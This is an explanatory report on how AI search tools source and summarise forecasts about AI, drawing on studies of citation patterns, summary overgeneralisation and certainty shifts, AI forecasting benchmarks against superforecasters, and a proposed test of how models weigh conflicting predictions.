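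AI search appears to favour independent coverage over companies' own pages. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources cited by a version of GPT-4o with Google's top ten results, using requests such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10". For software in the United States, 72.7% of the AI system's sources were independent media and review sites and 26.7% were companies' own sites. Google's results were 45.4% independent and 43.7% company-owned. For cars, independent sites made up 81.9% of the AI system's sources and 45.1% of Google's.

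Other systems rely more heavily on company pages. In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash drew 46% of its sources from independent sites and 46% from company sites, while Perplexity drew 50% and 39%. Only 26% of Google's ordinary results came from company sites, because many more came from forums and social media. AI systems strongly favoured independent sites when users were comparing products, but differed widely on requests for information. A question about when AI will do most office work is closer to a request for information than to a product comparison.

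A company's prediction can also reach a user through another company. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) examined which pages AI systems cited in answers that might mention a particular brand. The brand's own website accounted for 2.9% of citations, while other companies' commercial sites, including those of competitors and vendors in the same market, accounted for 75.2%. Avoiding one vendor's website therefore gives little protection if the search returns four rivals that would gain from the same prediction about office work.

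The share of user-written pages also depends on the task and the definition. GPT-4o cited almost none in the product rankings. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied systems that run many searches and write long reports. Across 176 questions, user-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 17% to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved. The study counted Wikipedia as user-written, which matters because *User First Intelligence* describes an audit in which Wikipedia was the most-cited website across five AI search systems.

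All these studies classify websites or pages instead of the claims on them. Suleyman's Financial Times interview would count as independent coverage, even though the prediction in it came from a Microsoft executive. Favouring independent media may therefore reduce the number of sales pages in an answer more than the number of promotional claims.

### Page features that attract citations

Once a search has found a page, the page's style affects how much of the answer draws on it. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, gave a Gemini model five pages for each question, rewrote one page, and measured that page's share of the answer. Before the rewrite, the share was 20.2%, close to an equal share among the five pages.

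| Change to the page | Share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Added statistics | 23.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 23.9% |
| Added quotations | 24.8% |
| More fluent writing | 27.8% |

On a second set of questions, added statistics raised the share only from 19.4% to 19.9%, while an authoritative tone raised it to 22.1%. These gains don't necessarily mean the model accepted the page's claims, because a page can supply more of an answer's wording without determining its conclusion. Wan and colleagues found that a more confident tone usually didn't help a page's claims prevail when pages disagreed.

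*AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) found that AI answer engines were more likely to cite business software pages with visible dates, a clear structure and good machine-readable descriptions. Well-presented forecasts should benefit, since they usually contain dates and statistics. But promotional pages could benefit too, because a vendor can add dates, statistics and quotations much faster than it can build a record of accurate predictions.

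No published study appears to have classified the sources AI search cites when people ask about AI's future. Such a study would need to record who first made each prediction as well as who published it, so that ten newspaper articles about Suleyman's interview count as one promotional claim instead of ten independent reports.

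## What summaries do to probabilities and caveats

After a search, a language model condenses the pages it found into a few sentences. This can easily change a forecast, because the qualifications are part of the prediction. A faithful summary keeps the event as the forecaster defined it, the dates of the event and the forecast, the probability or range, the forecaster's name, and the spread of views if several people made forecasts. It also keeps any conditions, such as an assumption that governments won't slow AI development.

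### A forecast with parts missing

*AI 2027* is a story, but the AI Futures Project published forecasts alongside it. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder" for internal use, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Their forecasts assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains.

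| Forecaster, April 2025 | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, combined | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance on each side, so Lifland gave at least a 10% chance that superhuman coders would arrive after 2050 or never. A summary could report all this in two or three sentences. The next table shows what can happen when part of it is left out.

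| Missing part | What the reader is told | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Lifland expects superhuman AI in 2030 | The forecast covered only coding |
| Date of the forecast | Lifland's models point to 2027 or 2028 | Lifland revised both models a month later, to 2029 and 2030 |
| Range | Superhuman coders will arrive in 2030 | Lifland considered dates from 2026 to after 2050 plausible |
| Forecaster | Lifland expects superhuman coders in 2033 | That was FutureSearch's median |
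| Spread of views | Forecasters expect superhuman coders in 2030 | The medians ran from 2028 to 2033 |
| Conditions | Superhuman coders have even odds of arriving by 2030, whatever governments do | Lifland assumed no government slowdown |

The number in the title *AI 2027* causes a further problem. In the forecasters' models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder, but the median was often later. The two can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, Lifland estimated how long AI would take to become fast and cheap enough once it had most of the other necessary skills. The median was 6.9 months, with an 80% range of 1 to 48 months. Lifland used a lognormal distribution, for which

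most likely value = median × e^(−σ²)

where σ measures the spread and is about 1.5 here. The most likely value is therefore only about 0.7 months, or three weeks. Someone who reported "three weeks" and someone who reported "seven months" would both be describing the same estimate.

Journalists have confused these figures. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied it had been confident about 2027. Several outlets also compared its old most likely year with newer medians, which exaggerated how far its views had moved. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, so measuring from 2027 instead of 2028 adds a year to the change. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used Lifland's assumptions. The group accepts that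 it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. A model that retrieves one of these articles could summarise it accurately and still misreport the forecast.

The story's details are even less suitable for quoting as predictions. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the story's AIs develop.

A summary must also include the date of each forecast, because forecasters change their views. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a related coding milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before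 2028.

The post's subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A model that relied on the subtitle alone would miss the definitions, the probability, and the condition that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. That condition matters because the post calls for such a slowdown. If AI companies took that advice and the milestone didn't arrive in 2027, the forecast wouldn't have failed.

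### Broader conclusions than the source

No published study appears to have measured how accurately models summarise forecasts. The closest evidence comes from summaries of scientific papers. Like forecasts, these papers contain conclusions that apply only under stated conditions.

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether each text contained a broad conclusion, which they defined as a statement about a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", a result in the present tense, or a recommendation. In one trial, two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for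 such patients.

The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. The last column shows the results when the researchers told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, with the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
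| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The accuracy instruction worsened the results of every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted more of it, but they didn't test this.

They also compared three GPT and DeepSeek systems' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad conclusions. That figure is a ratio of odds (4.85) rather than percentages, so if half of the experts' summaries had contained such conclusions, 83% of the models' would have. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

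Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as broadening a result, but the broader claim may still be justified if other research supports it. The equivalent change to a forecast is harder to defend. If "the median panel member gave even odds by 2050" becomes "experts expect it by 2050", the reader no longer learns that the median member thought it equally likely not to happen by then.

Nobody appears to have repeated this study directly with newer models. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025), examined how people interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Members of the public took them to apply more broadly than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek interpreted them more broadly still. When a model overstates how widely a claim applies, readers may therefore add to the overstatement.

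Other checks have been more favourable to models. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements about the contributions of 50 papers against the papers themselves. They judged 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. A model can evidently restate what a paper contributes without inventing anything, but it may still leave out the limits on a result.

News may be harder for models. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* cites a BBC study in which more than half of models' answers about the news had significant problems, including wrong attributions and missing context. The study didn't specifically test news about AI.

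### From "may" to "will"

A summary can keep a claim's scope and still change how certain it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 scientific findings, either as paraphrases or as if for the New York Times. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which.

To check this method, 129 people judged a sample of 240 pairs from the study. They often disagreed with one another, but GPT-5.4 mini matched their average judgment better than a typical individual did. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to overall patterns but not to individual sentences.

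The next table shows how often each model changed the certainty of a finding when rewriting it as news.

| Model | Rewrite more certain | Rewrite less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
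| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

The Claude and Gemini models added certainty more often than they removed it, while GPT-5.4 removed it twice as often as it added it. On sentences from radiology reports, though, GPT-5.4 usually added certainty when it changed anything. So not every model exaggerates every kind of text. Real news stories about the same findings differed from those findings in certainty in only 23.9% of cases, but the comparison isn't fair because journalists may have had other information.

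The models' tendency to add certainty was strongest where the original was tentative. Four of the five models in the main experiment strengthened 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings, but weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones. If models treat forecasts the same way, their summaries will change cautious forecasts more than promotional ones.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models tend to strengthen claims they already accept, and found no meaningful connection. A model might therefore make a prediction sound firmer even if it would rate that prediction as doubtful when asked directly.

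Repeated rewriting sometimes increased certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A prediction is rewritten twice if a chatbot turns a report into a blog post and an AI search tool then summarizes the post.

In a test closer to ordinary summarising, Belem and colleagues gave five models 500 whole abstracts. Between 15% and 25% of the claims the researchers could match changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They haven't yet checked this version of the method properly against human judgements.

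Telling a model to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and not invent anything reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often. General instructions had reduced errors without correcting the lean towards certainty, so a user should name what to preserve, such as the probability or the range.

The two studies reached conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's wording varies. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at zero, the least random setting, and recommend using it. Belem and colleagues found that models changed the level of certainty more often at zero, mostly by increasing it. The studies measured different faults in different models, so neither result justifies a general rule for forecasts.

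Forecasts also differ from scientific findings because they often express uncertainty as a number. A model might copy "35%" more reliably than it preserves "may", or it might leave the number out, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Many predictions about AI don't include a numerical probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear how likely Anthropic considers its prediction. Phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, but other statements by the company read differently. A faithful summary should quote the phrase and add that Anthropic gave no clear probability. Replacing the phrase with "will" or "could" would imply a level of confidence that Anthropic didn't clearly state.

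Summaries of interviews can also lose caveats, because speakers hedge with casual phrases that look like clutter on the page. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Compression removed more conversational hedges than it added formal ones, although the effect depended on how the researchers prepared the input. Summarizing an interview could easily turn an executive's "I think, maybe, within a couple of years" into "within two years" in a similar way.

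### What readers do with the answer

Confident text from a model can change people's answers even when they have money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people to take a ten-question quiz that included at least three questions about future events. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

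| | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, and lowered it more when arguing for the wrong one.

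Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words that express complete certainty, such as "totally", and that these partly accounted for its advantage. Claude also hedged less, but hedging had no clear effect on whether people followed the advice, so the study doesn't show that deleting "may" from a forecast makes it more persuasive. The researchers had instructed Claude to persuade, which people don't normally do when they ask for a summary.

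Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. They could sometimes recognise a wrong answer and then trust Claude less. Someone reading a forecast about AI in 2035 can't learn from its mistakes that quickly.

Summaries can also influence readers without any conversation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on four debated public issues, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position. People don't always act on their intentions, but these results make it plausible that a one-sided summary of AI's future could affect career plans or support for regulation.

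A forecast summary is most likely to change how probable readers think an outcome is without changing whether they expect it, and many experiments would miss this effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes such shifts within a side from switching sides. For example, someone who raises their estimate of the chance that AI will do most office work by 2030 from 10% to 40% still thinks it unlikely. A yes-or-no question would record no change, even though that person may now have good reason to plan differently.

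Professionals aren't necessarily more careful. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites research in which experts accepted models' suggestions with little revision. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much either. Bittel describes a study in which people and four chatbots answered trivia questions and predicted football results and Academy Award winners. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates of how well they had done, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident. The researchers tested successive older models over two years, so current ones may do better.

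Models' answers can also affect later surveys. Some researchers use models in place of human respondents. Judging by the narrow range of answers that Kauk found, a survey about AI's future that did this would report far more agreement than exists among experts. People who consult a chatbot before answering an ordinary survey could narrow its results in the same way. The published results might then enter later models' training data as if they were independent human opinion. These effects on AI forecasts are a reasonable inference, but nobody appears to have measured them.

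### Exaggerating and playing down

Errors in either direction can be expensive. Suppose a sound forecast gives AI a 35% chance of taking over most of an office's work within three years, and a manager reads a summary of it. Training the staff now would cost £10,000, but the firm would lose £40,000 if AI took over the work and the staff were unprepared. Without training, the expected loss is 0.35 × £40,000 = £14,000, so the training is worth buying.

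If the summary calls the forecast "speculative", the manager may put the chance at 10%. The expected loss then appears to be only £4,000, and the manager skips the training.

If the manager reads in the summary that AI "will" take over the work, they may stop hiring altogether. Suppose this would save £20,000 if AI took over and cost £30,000 in lost business if it didn't. At a 35% chance of AI taking over, the expected loss is £12,500 (0.65 × £30,000 − 0.35 × £20,000). Stopping hiring makes sense only if the chance is above 60%.

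Past AI predictions include examples of both dangers. A hospital that had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been short of staff. A mathematician who had relied on researchers' median date of 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem would have been unprepared for 2026.

Summaries can distort warnings as well as promises. If a model reduces the November forecast from the AI Futures Project to "some researchers worry about rapid progress", a policymaker won't learn how likely the forecasters think AI is to beat top experts before 2028. If the model writes that this "will happen in 2027" and it doesn't, the policymaker may dismiss later warnings.

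Exaggeration is the more obvious concern because models already favour AI when they give advice, but GPT-5.4's news rewrites show that some models can understate instead. If an instruction makes a model exaggerate and understate equally often, its summaries may be unbiased on average but still mislead the people who rely on them. One manager may skip the training after reading an understated summary, while another may stop hiring after reading an exaggerated one.

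## Whether skill at forecasting carries over to judging forecasts

Some AI systems now predict events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, which seems to imply that they judge sources well. To forecast whether a company will launch a product by June, a system reads the company's announcements, reporters' accounts and analysts' doubts. If it gave the announcements too much weight, it would assign high probabilities to launches that never happened, and its Brier score would get worse. A system with an excellent score must therefore be giving promotional claims about the right weight.

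This argument works only if a model can't score well without judging sources. One way to score well without judging them is to know how rarely things change. In Lu and Zhang's test of forecasting with and without news, answering 15% to every question beat both models. Another way is to copy a probability from people who have already weighed the sources.

### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

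In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily account for the gap between its score and the superforecasters'. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

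Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this important because market questions often require judgement about unusual events, while dataset questions reward looking up data. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027, so parity came slightly early.

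### What the systems do that a chatbot doesn't

Cassi's software breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. This process probably involves some weighing of sources, but an article can pass the relevance and recency filter even if it comes from a vendor with a poor record.

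These extra steps matter a great deal. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own analyses and other research, found that winning bots in its autumn 2025 tournament called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. The five best bots gained as much from their extra software as they would have from about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

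Some of the accuracy comes from adjusting probabilities after the models have produced them. In a method called Platt scaling, a developer uses resolved questions to choose two numbers, a and b, for the formula

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

where p is the model's probability and p′ is the corrected one. If a is 1.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. Metaculus found that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. The correction makes a system more accurate without changing how it read a single article.

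A chatbot asked when AI will do most office work gets little or none of the support that forecasting systems receive. Even the simple bots that Metaculus runs for comparison are given a resolution rule, a long summary of recent news and today's date. They must also describe how each outcome could come about before giving a probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised systems on well-defined forecasting questions. But a casual question about office work has no resolution rule for the model to apply.

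### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems now match superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. AI systems have improved since then, while the human scores have stayed the same. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams beat individuals. The benchmark may therefore understate what superforecasters can do, but this evidence doesn't show that a team of them would still lead.

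The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged part of the problem. The latest systems and the original superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty and warns that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. It also says the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Repeated evaluations could also favour AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected one system to pass the human mark "by chance" given enough evaluations.

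The institute planned a fresh superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having professional forecasters answer some of the same new questions as the bots in each tournament. It hides their forecasts from the bots, then compares the combined forecast of the professionals with that of the top bots, which it selects using other questions. For a yes-or-no question,

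bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave that outcome 49% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots would score about −20. Zero means the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
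| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December. In July, Good Judgment said that Metaculus's professionals led every contest "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results, published later, don't fit that description.

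The best individual professionals still do slightly better than the best individual bots. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in the summer four did. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

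These contests are stronger evidence than the tests behind many earlier claims of parity. Those tests used questions that had already resolved, so the answers may have been in a model's training data or search results.

### Prices that have already weighed the sources

The best systems' skill is therefore real, but much of it may come from market prices. Some of the traders who set a price have read the company's announcements and discounted them. A system that starts from the price benefits from their judgment without having to assess the announcements itself.

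ForecastBench includes a recent market price in the prompt for each market question. According to Good Judgment, the Forecasting Research Institute had previously found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a system would score by submitting the price unchanged. The benchmark's index is

100 × (1 − √B)

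where B is the average Brier score after adjusting for difficulty. Higher is better, and a Brier score of 0.25 gives an index of 50.

| Forecast on market questions | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

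The baseline models gained about 16 points from seeing the price, but would have done even better by repeating it. These models received no news, so a system that searches the web should do better than 51.5 without a price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests.

Copying the price can't fully explain Cassi's result, though, since its index was almost six points above the price's. Both Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price in an uncorrected test. Dominus considers that test fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so they had the same advantage.

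Other evidence on whether AI forecasts add information to market prices is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known firm, found that models added almost none. But in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, Flahavan describes a specialised system, AIA Forecaster, that was less accurate than busy markets. Combining its forecasts with the market price was still more accurate than using the price alone. The system's extra software may explain the difference, as extra software does in Metaculus's tournaments.

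Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, the market-implied chance was in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored best on that one decision.

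Relying on a good market price is sensible and is one way of choosing the better source. However, the price is easy to recognize as a probability and needs little interpretation. A model that uses it well might still be unable to distinguish a panel whose forecasts have been scored from a confident vendor when a search returns only articles.

### Accuracy on questions about AI

A system can score well overall and still forecast poorly in one subject. Metaculus's spring tournament included questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026, but the team scores combine these with questions about elections, health, sport and many other subjects.

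In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of AI advances separately. They gave people and GPT-4o the same background evidence on 100 advances and asked whether each would happen, which of four approaches would achieve it, and when.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether it would happen | 73.0% | 52.5% |
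| Correct on the approach | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date score (1 = exact month) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o was old when the study appeared in May 2026, and its training data ended in October 2023. The people also had an advantage, because they took part after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but knowing how fast AI had progressed since 2023 could have helped them with the rest. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how today's best systems would do against people.

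Wu and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a larger set of advances from eight scientific fields. The six models were right only 45% to 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Accuracy was close to chance in every field, including AI. But many of the false statements were altered versions of real findings, so the questions may have depended on fine details that few experts could have predicted.

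The models were better at dating AI advances than those in most other fields, but they tended to expect advances too late. GPT-5.4's median error was 6.5 months and GPT-4o's was 26 months. This lateness may partly reflect how the researchers chose the advances. They included only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so the results don't count errors where a model predicted 2025 for an advance that still hasn't happened.

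One question avoids that problem because the researchers wrote it before anyone knew the answer. In April 2026, the best score on a version of the computer-use benchmark OSWorld was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when that score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

More recent systems have made a similar mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of about 0.90. One surprise is weak evidence, but it fits superforecasters' long record of underestimating AI progress, and it suggests that AI forecasters may have acquired the same bias from humans along with their forecasting skill.

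Metaculus instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most forecasting questions, and it would help a model discount a vendor's claim that offices will be automated by next year, but it would also make the model discount a well-founded forecast of rapid progress. A system can therefore earn an excellent general forecasting score by giving all bold predictions a low probability, without distinguishing the well-founded ones from the rest.

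### Questions with no price and no early answer

Long-range questions about AI lack the two aids that forecasting systems use most easily, market prices and known outcomes. There is seldom a reliable market price for when AI will do most office work, so a system must weigh panel reports, company claims and dismissals itself. Developers also can't use Platt scaling to correct forecasts about 2040 until enough of those forecasts have resolved, and a correction fitted to questions about the next three months may be wrong for the next 15 years.

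Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters who do well can count for more on distant questions. They say that extending these track records to longer periods is an open problem. If AI systems entered these tournaments, the results would at least show whether they still underestimate AI progress over a year or two.

Forecasting skill doesn't always transfer, even between different kinds of short-range questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on these. Many serious forecasts about AI are conditional, including those that assume no government will slow its development. A system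 that handles conditions badly could misjudge such a forecast even after correctly identifying it as the best source available.

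## How to test a model directly and improve its weighing

Researchers have developed most of the methods for a direct test through experiments with trivia, invented disputes and news, but nobody appears to have applied them to predictions about AI.

### Choosing the questions

Testers would start with yes-or-no questions about AI that resolved after the model's training data ended, such as whether a benchmark score passed a given level by a given date. Each question needs two conflicting predictions, one from a forecaster with a published record and one that nobody can score. The second will rarely include a probability. If a vendor writes that something is "almost certain", two people who haven't seen the model's answers should separately estimate the probability a reader would infer from those words.

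The questions should include hopeful and dismissive predictions, with some of each that proved right and some that proved wrong. Otherwise a model could do well by discounting every bold claim or believing every one. The examples below show all four cases, but they are too old for testing a current model, which may have learned the outcomes in training.

| | Prediction proved wrong | Prediction proved right |
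|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code by 2025 | Eric Schmidt: AI will make rapid progress on unsolved mathematics |
| Dismissive | Gary Marcus: Schmidt's forecast is "pure fantasy" | Invented columnist in 2024: few Americans will call technology the country's main problem in 2025 |

### Running the test

For each question, the testers make six requests, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones:

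1. Give the model the question and its resolution rule, without any sources, and ask for a probability.
2. Add both predictions, with the real names and records of the people who made them.
3. Replace the real names with invented ones.
4. Keep the invented names and exchange the two records.
5. Restore the records and add four copies of the unaccountable prediction from other websites.
6. Give the model the original documents and ask for a summary.

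The invented names matter most in the fourth request. If the testers told a model that Mustafa Suleyman had an excellent forecasting score, it might discount the score because of what it had already learned about him. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh scientific and spiritual testimony, avoids this problem by using fictional informants with assigned records and keeping each claim the same whoever makes it.

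Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, and a software vendor's promotional claim amounts to a 90% chance. The table gives invented results for two models.

| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | 40% | 60% |
| Real names | 45% | 66% |
| Invented names | 42% | 60% |
| Records exchanged | 78% | 62% |
| Four extra copies of the claim | 44% | 76% |
| Parts of the forecast kept in the summary | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

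The weight that a model appears to give the promotional claim is

weight = (answer − forecast) / (claim − forecast)

With invented names, Model B's weight is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.5, so it seems to give the vendor and the forecaster equal influence. Model A's weight is 0.2. Reading the vendor's words as 99% instead of 90% would lower Model B's weight to 0.43, so the testers should check whether their conclusions depend on that reading.

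Exchanging the records changes Model A's answer by 36 points and Model B's by only 2. Each extra copy of the claim changes Model A's answer by half a point and Model B's by 4. The testers count how many of six parts the summary keeps: the event, the dates, the probability or range, the forecaster's name, the spread of views and any conditions.

How far the answer should move after the exchange depends on how informative the records are, so a larger movement isn't always better. Testers could vary this by giving the forecaster eight past forecasts in one version and 80 in another, with the same average score. The longer record is less likely to result from luck, so exchanging it should move the answer further.

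### Why one answer proves little

Model B answered 60% both with and without the sources, so it may have ignored both predictions rather than given the claim half the weight. Testers can distinguish these explanations only by changing the evidence and checking how the answer responds.

The outcome of a single event doesn't show which model weighed its sources better either, because the model that weighed them worse may get the better score. If the event happens, Model B's 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 and Model A's 42% gets 0.34 (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, Model B gets 0.36 and Model A gets 0.18.

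Models also give different answers to the same request. Lu and Zhang ran one of their news-reading systems twice on 500 questions, changing only the random seed. Its forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% of them crossed 50%. A 2-point movement on one question therefore can't be distinguished from random variation. If differences of that size follow a bell curve, their average over 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so a real movement of 2 points would start to be detectable.

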